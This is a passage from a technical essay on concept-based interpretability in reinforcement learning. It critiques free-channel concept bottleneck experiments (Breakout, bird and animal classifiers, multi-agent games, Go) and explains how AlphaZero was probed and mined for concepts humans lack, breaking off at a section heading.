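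The extra information may be in the concept neurons rather than the free neuron. The concept neurons only approximate d₁ and d₂, and their errors could carry information. For example, if the first concept neuron's output were always slightly too high near the left wall, the decision part could learn to use the error as a sign that the wall was close. This would be leakage, and the higher score would not be due to the free neuron. Dai and colleagues do not report how closely the concept neurons matched their labels. Leakage through the free channel is also a risk. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) describes an unconstrained path beside the concepts as "leak-prone".

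Or the 25 points could be luck. Dai and colleagues describe training as unstable and very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which took them a substantial amount of time to tune. They merged five runs for the network with the free neuron, against ten for the agent that received d₁ and d₂, and give no figure for the spread between runs. Suppose that 350 and 325 are averages and that individual runs have a standard deviation of σ in both groups. The standard error of the difference is then

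σ√(1/5 + 1/10) ≈ 0.55σ

Twenty-five points would be at least two standard errors only if σ were about 23 points or less. That is a narrow spread for scores of over 300 from an unstable method.

### What the comparison leaves out

More runs alone would not show that the free neuron caused the higher score, because the two agents also had different inputs. The agent that scored 325 received exact values of d₁ and d₂. The agent that scored 350 had to work them out from an image, which should have been a disadvantage, but the image also showed the bricks. In addition, 325 is only a lower bound on the score achievable from d₁ and d₂, so a better-trained agent might reach 350 using those two distances alone.

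Dai and colleagues do not report results for the same image network trained on the same two concepts without a free neuron, which is the comparison needed to isolate the free neuron's effect. The network without embedded concepts cannot serve as this baseline, because removing the concepts also removes the training signal that seems to have made learning possible.

They also did not try to find out what the free neuron had learned. They already had a function that locates the ball, so they could have plotted the neuron's output against the ball's horizontal position. If the neuron responded to something more complicated, the newer method in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) might help. It defines simple true-or-false concepts about game states, joins them with logical operations and looks for combinations that match a neuron's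 activity. In Breakout, such a combination might be "the ball is near the left wall and low".

No one appears to have published a replication. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the experiment among eight works that turn an agent's observations into a more readable form, and says it stands out for its use of prior knowledge.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reported the closest later experiment in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They write that, to their knowledge, no one had yet explored concept methods in reinforcement learning, so they probably arrived at the idea independently. They ran the comparison missing from the Breakout experiment, using agents that defend a goal in a simulated game of tag.

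With two players on each side, defenders trained on five kinds of concept and no free channel won 83% of games. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed two of these concepts, the opponents' relative position and orientation, the win rate fell to 23%. Adding a free channel of 23 neurons to the remaining three raised it to 51%, recovering nearly half of the loss. With three players on each side, the free channel raised the win rate from 27% to 55%.

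This is better evidence that a free channel can make up for missing concepts, but it is not very reliable because the free-channel figures come from only two training runs per setting. In the two-player game their standard deviation was 35 percentage points, so the two runs must have differed by about 50 points or more. Zabounidis and colleagues say that some runs did about as well as those with the full set of concepts, while others did much worse. With five players on each side, the agents with a free channel won 32% of games, about the same as an ordinary network without concepts.

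In both experiments, the researchers left out information they already had, so an agent that recovered it learned more than the concepts it was given but nothing new to people. The same would be true if the free neuron in Breakout had learned something about the bricks, since any player can see them.

### Controls that would settle it

The most useful addition to the Breakout experiment would be a set of image networks whose free neuron always outputs the same constant. They would match the original network in architecture, input and training on the two concepts. If both kinds of network were tuned equally and run at least ten times each, with every run reported separately, the difference in score would estimate how much the free neuron adds. Repeating the comparison with the bricks hidden in the image would show whether the gain depends on them, although the agent might then play worse for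 other reasons.

Another test, which needs only the trained agent, would be to replace the free neuron's output on each frame during play with its output from a randomly chosen frame, and record the final score. This avoids two weaknesses of the noise test, because it keeps the neuron's natural scale and measures the damage in points. If the score hardly changed, the trained agent would not be relying on the neuron, though the neuron might still have helped during training.

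To check for leakage, the experimenter could train the decision part on the exact values of d₁ and d₂ instead of the concept neurons' estimates. If the advantage over networks with a constant free neuron disappeared, the concept neurons had probably been carrying the extra information. The experimenter could then compare the free neuron's output with the ball's position and the remaining bricks, using frames from new games.

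A further version would replace the free neuron with a third concept neuron, trained to match the ball's horizontal position. If this version scored 400 while the free-neuron version stayed at 350, the network would be able to use the missing information but unable to find all of it from reward alone. If both versions stopped at 350, the problem would more likely be the network or its training, and the 50-point shortfall would be weak evidence of what a free neuron can discover.

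## Whether the free channel holds new information

A free channel can raise a score while only duplicating the concepts beside it, so even a clear gain in the Breakout score would not have shown what the free neuron held. Researchers who build interpretable image classifiers have studied this problem closely, and their tests can be applied to agents.

### Why concept models acquired free channels

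In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, a network that has to pass through human-specified concepts on the way to its answer. Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the example of a model that detects arthritis in MRI scans. One part of the network, f, estimates concepts such as the spacing of the knee joint and the presence of bone spurs. A second part, g, grades the arthritis from those estimates alone:

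c = f(x), y = g(c)

If a doctor notices that the model missed a bone spur, they can correct that one concept, and g then recalculates the grade. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

If the grade depends on something that isn't on the list, g never receives it, and accuracy falls. Marcou and colleagues describe several remedies. Mahinpei and colleagues' 2021 hybrid model puts unlabelled neurons beside the concepts. A later design leaves the concept model unchanged and adds the output of a second, unrestricted predictor to the concept model's output. Another adds unlabelled directions and then tries to match them to further concepts that people can interpret. The concept embedding model represents each concept with a long vector instead of a single number.

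The free neuron in Breakout belongs to this family, although the 2018 classifiers it came from are two years older than the bottleneck model.

### How a free channel copies the concepts

The monkey's box example shows how a copy can arise. Suppose a network has one concept neuron for the red light, one for the green light and one free neuron. The two concepts already determine the best action, so the free neuron cannot add any information that would help choose it.

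The network can bring both its concept error and its task error to zero in two ways. After reading the two lights correctly, it can work out the action from them, or it can compute "red and green are both on" in the free neuron and choose the action from that neuron alone. Both solutions score equally well on the objective. The second may even be easier to reach, since the layers before the free neuron can compute the answer and the decision part only has to use one number.

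In the second network, the concept neurons are perfectly accurate but have no effect on the monkey. Someone inspecting them would see "red on, green on" just before the box opened and would probably take that as the reason.

Information can also leak through the concept neurons, as may have happened in Breakout. Suppose the network has only a red-light neuron and no free channel, so the best return should be 0. The neuron is supposed to output 1 when the red light is on, but training allows small errors. It could output 0.95 for red and green, 0.85 for red and blue, and 0 otherwise. Both nonzero values round to "on", and the mean squared error is only about 0.006. But when the red light is on, the output also shows whether the green light is on, so the decision part can open the box whenever the output exceeds 0.9, which raises the return from 0 to 2.5.

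This leakage stops if each concept is rounded to 0 or 1 before the decision part reads it. Marcou and colleagues use such a "hard" model, from Havasi and colleagues (2022), as one of their baselines without leakage. A hard concept can still carry other information if the network systematically gives it the wrong value. For example, the red-light neuron could output 0 for the red-and-blue pattern, but it would then be wrong on one pattern in four, which anyone checking its accuracy would notice.

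### Telling a copy from an addition

Switching off the free channel in a trained network does not show whether the channel adds information or only copies what the network already has. If the monkey's free neuron duplicates the two lights and the decision part uses only that neuron, switching it off would ruin the monkey's decisions even though the neuron added no information. The Breakout experiment did not include a second network trained without the free channel as a control. In the monkey example, such a network would learn to use the two lights and perform just as well.

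Another test is to overwrite a concept neuron with its true value and see whether the action changes. If the neuron is wrong about a green light and correcting it never changes the action, the action doesn't depend on that neuron. A change shows that the concept matters, though the free channel may still hold a partial copy of it. Correcting all the concepts together is more informative. If the network then performs better than any policy that uses only the true concepts could, it must be getting information from outside them.

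Designers can also try to prevent copying during training. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, does this in an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. The model represents each concept by a vector and uses one extra vector for everything the concepts leave out. Training penalizes the average absolute inner product between the extra vector and the concept vectors, which pushes the extra vector towards being perpendicular to each of them.

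Perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. If a concept with value c appears as (c, 0) and the free channel contains (0, c), their inner product is zero and the copy is exact. A measure of statistical dependence would catch this, but dependence is a poor guide to whether the channel adds anything. Suppose that the red light is the monkey's only concept:

| What the free neuron contains | Can the red light predict it? | Bits it adds about the best action | Best return |
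|---|---|---|---|
| The red light again | Completely | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss | No | 0 | 0 |
| The green light | No | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 for red and green, otherwise 0 | Partly | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A penalty on dependence would rule out the copy but not the coin toss. It would also discourage the single number in the last row, which is as useful as the green light. A penalty that compares the free neuron with one concept at a time can miss a copy. For example, if the concepts are the red and green lights, the blue light is statistically independent of each, although the two together determine it.

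The remaining test is to decode the free channel, usually with a probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal values. If the probe can recover a listed concept, the channel contains at least a partial copy of it. If the probe recovers an unlisted concept, the experimenter has identified part of the channel's other content. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has already thought of. It can also detect information that the network holds but never uses.

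### Birds and animals with most of their concepts removed

Marcou and colleagues designed their residual model so that correcting a concept also changes the free channel. The network represents each concept and free variable with a logit, which is a probability converted to an unbounded scale where 0 means a probability of one half. For each image, it estimates a joint Gaussian distribution over the logits, with an average for each logit and a covariance for each pair. The covariance indicates how much two logits tend to be wrong in the same direction on that image.

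When someone corrects a concept, the model applies the standard rule for updating one Gaussian variable after observing another. With one concept and one free variable, the rule is

new average of r = μ_r + (cov(r, c) / var(c)) × (z − μ_c)

where μ_r and μ_c are the original averages and z is the corrected logit. To avoid extreme values, the model sets z from the range of its own predictions in training. A "yes" becomes the 95th percentile of the probabilities it gave for that concept, and a "no" becomes the 5th.

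Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3, a logit of −0.85, to a bird having a yellow breast, and a birdwatcher corrects this to "yes". If the 95th percentile is a probability of 0.95, the concept's logit rises by 3.79 to z = 2.94. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, a free variable's logit rises by half as much, say from −1 to 0.90, which raises its probability of being "on" from 0.27 to 0.71. The model then draws a 0 or 1 for each free variable and passes these values and the concepts to a linear classifier.

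A copy of the yellow breast in the free channel would therefore tend to change when the concept did, provided the two covary within a single image. Marcou and colleagues warn that the averages of a concept and a free variable can rise and fall together from one image to the next, even when the two covary little on any given image. Correcting the concept would then hardly change the free variable, and the old copy would remain.

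Marcou and colleagues tested the model on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The usual concept list for the birds has 112 yes-or-no items, and the list for the animals has 85. Each full list is enough to determine the right answer, so they cut the lists to 22 and 9 items to make them incomplete. They gave the model 20 free variables and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

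| Accuracy (%) | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Concepts and free channel | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

The free channel raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both tasks, but the bottom row shows that the two gains don't support the same conclusion. The animal model scored 91.8%, well above the 76.2% scored by a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts. A more powerful classifier would probably not have done much better. Animals of the same kind all have the same yes-or-no concept values, and a linear classifier can give each combination of values its own label, so its errors should come mainly from kinds that share a combination. The free channel must have helped the model tell those kinds apart.

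The bird model's free channel held some information that was missing from the 22 listed concepts. When all 22 were set to their true values, accuracy rose above 90%, compared with the 84.9% available from the true concepts alone. The model's uncorrected accuracy of 68.2% is weaker evidence because it is below 84.9%, so the free channel might only have compensated for mistakes in reading the listed concepts by holding a second, better estimate of them.

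Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, far more than are needed to name 200 species, so the free channel could have encoded the species directly and made the concepts irrelevant. To discourage this, Marcou and colleagues added a training penalty for errors that remain after all the concepts have been corrected. They then enlarged the bird model's free channel to 500 variables. Correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged without the penalty, but with it the model responded to corrections about as well as it had with 20 variables.

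Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the paper's authors, had argued earlier in 2026 that leakage isn't always a fault. Leakage is benign if it keeps extra information about the task while corrections to the concepts still work, and harmful if it interferes with those corrections. By this standard, the penalty made the leakage in the 500-variable model benign. But the standard concerns whether people can still steer the model, not whether the information is new. A channel may therefore contain only familiar facts even if its leakage is benign, and a real discovery could occur in a harmful channel along with a copy of the concepts.

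In these experiments, the researchers deleted the missing facts themselves. Ninety bird concepts and 76 animal concepts were available all along, and the animal model recovered enough of their information to come within a point of an ordinary network. This is a useful check on the method, because an experimenter who knows what is missing can see whether a free channel can replace it. But it tests whether a model can recover withheld knowledge, not whether it can discover new information. The full lists can't test discovery either, because they already determine the species, so there is nothing left to find about the answer.

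Marcou and colleagues did not establish whether the free variables matched the deleted concepts. They plotted the covariances for two animal photographs and found that different free variables were linked to different concepts, in patterns that changed with the image. They suggest that these patterns could help identify what each variable encodes, but leave this for later research.

### Incomplete concepts in reinforcement learning

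A complete list of concepts is harder to write for an agent than for a classifier. Balloch argues that predefined concepts can't realistically capture everything relevant in an agent's environment. For a robot that moves objects, a designer might list the objects in the scene but leave out which are visible or which one earns the reward. His model therefore has an extra vector for unnamed information.

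Grupen applied the bottleneck without a free channel. Each of his agents estimates concepts such as its teammate's position and orientation and chooses its action from those estimates alone. In one game, two agents play cooks who carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. Overwriting all of an agent's estimates about its teammate ruined the performance of a pair that had divided the work, but made no difference to a pair that worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen.

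When Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time in the cooks that coordinated, only overwriting orientation lowered the reward. To check that unnatural input values weren't causing the drop, he drew replacements from orientations the agents had encountered, and the reward still fell. Any test that removes a channel needs a similar check, because a network may fail on a strange input even if it wasn't relying on the information.

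He also trained new agents without orientation on the list of concepts. They came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. So an agent trained without one concept may rely instead on another already on the list, and the experimenter can't assume that a free channel would encode the deleted concept or anything new.

Zabounidis and colleagues added a free channel in their game of tag, but like Marcou and colleagues, they knew which concepts they had removed. Their test and Grupen's show how agents perform without a concept that the researchers already know.

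A free channel may also look valuable because the designers chose the wrong concepts from those they already had. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates that choice. Its method starts with a bank of yes-or-no human concepts and looks for a small subset that distinguishes situations with different consequences. The paper defines the Q-distance between two situations as the largest difference in Q-value for any single action. The abstraction error, ε, is the largest Q-distance between two situations that have the same values for all the chosen concepts.

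A small ε guarantees that the concepts are nearly sufficient. If γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, the return lost by using only the chosen concepts is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The guarantee can be very loose. A monkey that sees only the red light cannot tell red and green, where opening the box is worth 3.25, from red and blue, where it is worth 1.025. This is the worst confusion, and it makes ε equal to 2.225. With γ at 0.9, the formula allows a loss of up to 445, but the monkey loses 2.5 on average. The measure is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting a score.

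Raman and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers set thresholds on these numbers to make 12 yes-or-no concepts. Given perfect readings, an agent using three concepts chosen by their method scored 159% higher than one using concepts chosen by the best of three simpler rules.

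On a scale from 0 to 100, the agent's CartPole score was at most 38 with only two concepts, and at most 43 with concept predictors that were right 85% of the time. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the agent reached 77.

These gaps are large enough to mislead someone testing a free channel. If an agent had two concepts and a free neuron raised its score from 38 to 77, the neuron might only have picked up a third concept already in the bank. If the predictors were poor, the neuron might have supplied a better estimate of the same concepts, as the free channel in the bird model could have done. Even an agent with all 12 concepts would lack the exact angle of the pole, which the thresholds discard. A free neuron that recovered the angle could raise the score, but the angle is one of the four numbers the designers started with.

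A test for new information should compare the free channel with the best concepts people could have supplied, each read as accurately as possible. Raman and colleagues' method can help build that baseline by selecting concepts from a bank, but it can't find anything outside the bank.

### Concepts without human labels

Some researchers drop the human list and let the agent form all of its concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. Each agent compresses what it has seen and done into a fixed number of unlabelled slots and uses them to estimate the value of its actions. Further training objectives require each agent's slots to hold enough information to reconstruct its own observation, and the team's combined slots to hold enough to reconstruct the state of the whole game.

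In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, the design won more often than the established methods on the hardest maps. Eight slots were too few on complex maps, and 24 gave the steadiest results there but helped little on small ones.

The design also changes how the agents explore, so those wins don't show that the slots contain anything new. During training, the agents earn a bonus for reaching situations in which their next concepts are hard to predict. On one of the hardest maps, the full system won more than 90% of its games while a version without the bonus got stuck on poor strategies, so at least part of the advantage came from better exploration.

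To find out what the slots mean, Sun and colleagues measured how much a small change in each slot altered the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular ally or enemy. They then matched each part to a different slot so that the total effect was as large as possible. One slot was associated with a particular enemy unit, and it became much more active as the team began a counter-attack.

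This procedure can only name slots after parts of the observation. It also assigns a slot to every part, even when the best match is weak. A slot that combined several facts into a new tactical idea would get the name of one of those facts or no name. The procedure also measures what a slot contributes to reconstructing the scene, which may differ from what it contributes to choosing an action. The concepts that the paper interprets are therefore ways of sorting information people had already given the agent.

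*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) groups the hidden representations of an already trained agent. The agent plays Go on a 7 by 7 board instead of the usual 19 by 19. Its network reduces each position to 128 numbers, and a standard clustering method sorts these representations into 64 groups. A new policy then chooses its move knowing only which group the position belongs to. The groups serve as concepts, and the policy has no free channel beside them.

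This policy won about 99% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, matching the original agent. To test whether the groups affected its play, Pravetz took 500 positions and gave the policy a wrong group number five times for each. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Because the policy receives only the group number, that number must determine the move, so the figure mainly shows how often different groups lead to different moves.

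He also removed the groups one by one, playing a random legal move whenever the position fell into the chosen group. Over 500 games per group, the results were very uneven:

| Group | Share of positions | Win rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 100% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

The most common group, C47, mattered much less than C16, and removing three of the others slightly improved the win rate. How often a concept is active is evidently a poor measure of its importance. This is also a concern for the Breakout noise test, which counted every step equally. But random moves do damage in any position where a good move is essential, so the fall in win rate after removing C16 shows that its positions are critical. It doesn't show that the agent understands something special about them.

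Pravetz then tested whether one agent could use another's concepts. He matched the groups of two separately trained agents by similarity and copied the policy of one into the other without further training. The best pairing won 76.4% of its games. Another pair won 69.5% with matching and 9.2% without it. A random player won 3.5%.

Winning against this opponent is weak evidence of knowledge about Go, because a player that ignores the board can beat it more often than the agents with borrowed concepts did. One of Pravetz's agents put every position it met into the same group, so its policy had no information about the board, and it still won 98% of its games. When he tried a cruder way of matching groups, it matched all 64 to the same one, and the resulting policy won 97.2% of its games by always preferring the same move.

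The groups also depend on chance. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random seeds, the agreement between the results averaged 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A second measure, which is more tolerant of positions near the edge of a group, gave 0.587, which he takes as a sign of a stable underlying structure. The method also failed on Breakout, where an agent that had scored 15.1 points per life dropped to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to frames that the network represents similarly but that can require opposite moves, depending on the ball's direction.

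Since Pravetz didn't withhold any known concepts, a group such as C16 could in principle contain something that no Go player has named. He doesn't say what the positions in C16 have in common. To find out, someone would have to test how well familiar Go ideas, such as a threatened capture, predict which positions belong to the group. If those ideas left much of the group unexplained, and the unexplained part still helped against an opponent that a fixed move can't beat, that part would be worth showing to a strong player.

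## What AlphaZero learned that human concepts leave out

Go and chess are good games to search for knowledge that no person had, because players have left centuries of published games and a large literature to compare an agent with. Self-play agents have also become stronger than any person at both.

### Moves outside the human record

The best-known example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally have played at that stage. David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, told Wired that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. It could make that estimate because DeepMind had trained it on human games before having it play against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut,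 Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2023 study, calls the move exceptionally strong and uses it as a prominent example of M − H, the knowledge that machines have and people lack.

One move is limited evidence. AlphaGo's move was far from what people usually played, but a strong player can win despite a doubtful move, so the result alone doesn't show that the move was good. A single move also doesn't show what AlphaGo had learned that would apply to other positions.

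AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's next Go program, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

Playing well is a different skill from playing like a person, but the difference need not involve new ideas. A network that predicted human moves perfectly would repeat human mistakes, and a program could beat it just by making fewer of them.

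AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) compared how its opening moves and those of human players changed over time. At the start of training, AlphaZero's choice of first move had an entropy of 4.32 bits, equivalent to choosing at random among 20 equally likely moves. After a million training steps, this had fallen to 2.86 bits. The entropy of human first moves rose from 0.33 bits in games from 1400 to 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues are unsure why the trends differ, but they point out that the human record covers mostly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its own games as a beginner.

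Copies of AlphaZero trained from different random starting points favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two copies gave one of them, the Berlin defence, a probability of about 90%, while two others gave it less than 8%. A preference that depends on the random starting point is not a discovery about chess, so anyone who finds an unusual idea in one copy has reason to look for it in another.

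### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. MCTS uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, concentrating on moves that have a high probability or lead to positions with a high value. In training, AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict both the game's result and the move probabilities produced by the search. These probabilities are usually better than the network's own, so training on them improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

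McGrath and colleagues set the search aside and looked for human concepts in the network with probes. They defined a concept as any function that a program can compute from a position, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. They wrote 116 of these themselves and took others from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept and each layer, they looked for weights w that minimise

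L(g_w(z), c) + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the layer's activations (the outputs of its neurons), c is the true value of the concept, and g_w(z) is the probe's prediction, a weighted sum of the activations. L is the squared error. The last term penalises large weights, so the probe relies on few neurons. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts the sum to a probability.

McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested most of them on another 30,000. As a control, they also fitted probes to the raw position and to an untrained network. Many concepts were hard to read from either of these but easy to read from the trained AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. In many cases, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth of the network's 20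 blocks. They interpret the rise as an increase in the information that a linear probe can use.

AlphaZero also learned piece values close to the ones people use. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value estimate from the difference in piece counts alone, the weight of each piece relative to a pawn settled near its conventional value after 128,000 training steps. Subtler concepts, such as king safety, gained weight later than material did.

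These results describe the overlap between M and H, but they also suggest where to look for the rest of M. If human concepts stop becoming clearer halfway through the network, the second half must be doing something that the listed concepts don't describe. McGrath and colleagues think it is either choosing a move or computing features outside their set. They also split the activations into recurring patterns using a method that needs no labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

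### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

Some human concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. Prediction of Stockfish's measure of threats got better for much of training and then got worse. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have outgrown these concepts, but the declines alone don't prove it.

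In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues describe the deeper representations of another chess network, an 18-layer transformer, as "alien". They probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. Their best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15 (50% is no better than guessing).

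Ruoss and colleagues built this network with supervised learning, so it isn't a reinforcement learning agent. They trained it to predict how Stockfish 16 would evaluate the possible moves in positions from human games, and it never learned from its own play. The study is therefore evidence about how neural networks store human concepts, and it has little bearing on what an agent can discover by itself.

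The drop in accuracy may also be due to limits in the data and the probes. Lomasov and colleagues had 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess, far fewer than were used for each of AlphaZero's probes. Their most accurate method uses only one of the 79 tokens with which the network represents a position and a move, so a concept that deeper layers moved to other tokens would seem to vanish. Another of their probes uses all 79 tokens but was the least accurate, possibly because it had about 81,000 input numbers and few examples to learn from.

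In some networks, human concepts become easier to detect in deeper layers. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) probed Go networks for terms that players had used in written comments on games. These terms were easiest to predict from the later layers, both in a network trained by imitation and in one trained by reinforcement learning.

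A network can also discard a concept that it no longer needs. McGrath and colleagues could read a Stockfish score called imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer before its outputs. The score contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's value estimate.

Some agents play well while barely representing a concept that seems essential. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained an agent by self-play on a four-by-five board. They had built the game's full search tree, which showed that perfect play leads to a draw. The agent drew almost every game against itself, yet a linear probe found only a weak representation of whether the player to move was in check. A second agent, which played on a six-by-six board, represented check much more clearly.

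If a human concept really is absent from a network, it belongs to the part of H outside M. Showing that the network has a better idea in its place would also require finding that idea.

A probe's errors can suggest where to look for knowledge that a human concept leaves out. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions in which their probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange of pieces. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead by itself. The probe failed because the network held extra information, but any chess player would have known that the queen was in danger.

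### Contrasting the chosen line with rejected ones

Schut and colleagues search for concepts without starting from human labels. They use two versions of AlphaZero whose Elo ratings differ by 75 points, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. They select positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions choose different moves. The difference probably reflects something AlphaZero learned late in training.

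In each position, MCTS finds a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Every position along a line produces a set of activations in the network. Let z⁺_t be the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻_t those at the same depth in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues look for a vector v, with one weight for each neuron in the layer, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t ≤ T

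The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, used as a score for how strongly the concept is present. The constraints require this score to be at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected one, down to depth T. Minimising the norm ‖v‖₁, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of the weights to zero and helps keep irrelevant information out of the concept. The problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best solution.

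A vector of zeros trivially solves the formula as printed, because it satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version therefore has to require some gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the layer has three neurons. If the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, −1) at the first step and (2, −1, 1) at the second, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first neuron has a nonzero weight, because its activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, while each of the others is higher at one step and lower at the other.

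Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, so that a meaningless vector is less likely to satisfy all the constraints. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Even so, finding a vector is weak evidence of a concept. The layers that Schut and colleagues search have 16,384 neurons each, far more than the number of constraints, so some vector will almost always fit, whether or not it means anything. They acknowledge that many of their candidates represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The evidence for new concepts therefore depends mainly on how they choose the layers and filter the candidates.

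### Which layers might hold something new

To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a matrix with one row per position and one column per neuron, and calculated its rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If a layer had three neurons but the third always equalled the sum of the other two, the rank would be at most 2.

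| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues reports the same ranks. In layer 19, the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value outputs, AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than the human games, or about 5% more. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, they have 227 more. Schut and colleagues therefore search for concepts in these two layers. The input ranks are almost equal, which they take as a sign that the extra directions don't come simply from a greater variety of positions.

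At least 412 directions in AlphaZero's games are missing from the sampled human games, but the ranks don't show how many directions the two sets share. Since 7,857 and 8,269 add up to less than 16,384, the sets could share none, in which case the human games would also have thousands of directions of their own. Rank also counts a tiny variation the same as a central idea. And because the network learned only from AlphaZero's games, it may distinguish positions like those more finely than positions from human games. The higher ranks are a reason to search these layers for unknown concepts, but they don't show how many there are.

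### The teachability filter

A useful concept should help an agent that lacks it. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collect prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They use some of these for teaching and keep the others for a test. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, which understands chess but seldom finds the right moves in these positions. They measure this by the overlap between student and teacher:

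overlap = (test positions where both rank the same move first) / (all test positions)

They choose the latest version with an overlap below 0.2 and train it to minimise

Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x))

over the teaching positions x. Here π_t and π_s are the move probabilities of teacher and student, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Then they measure the overlap again on the test positions.

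After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it doesn't measure how many candidates failed because teaching had no effect.

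Students taught with prototypes of one concept also did better on random positions than students who had studied random positions, so the prototypes may have helped because they were good chess lessons in general. All of them came from positions that a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong, or at least played differently, and such positions could be instructive without sharing a particular concept.

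The test also measures how well the student agrees with AlphaZero, not whether its moves are best. AlphaZero is much stronger than the student, so copying it will usually help, but the student could also learn one of AlphaZero's errors. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and has been through an early stage of the same kind of training, so a lesson that works for it may not work for a person.

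### The novelty filter

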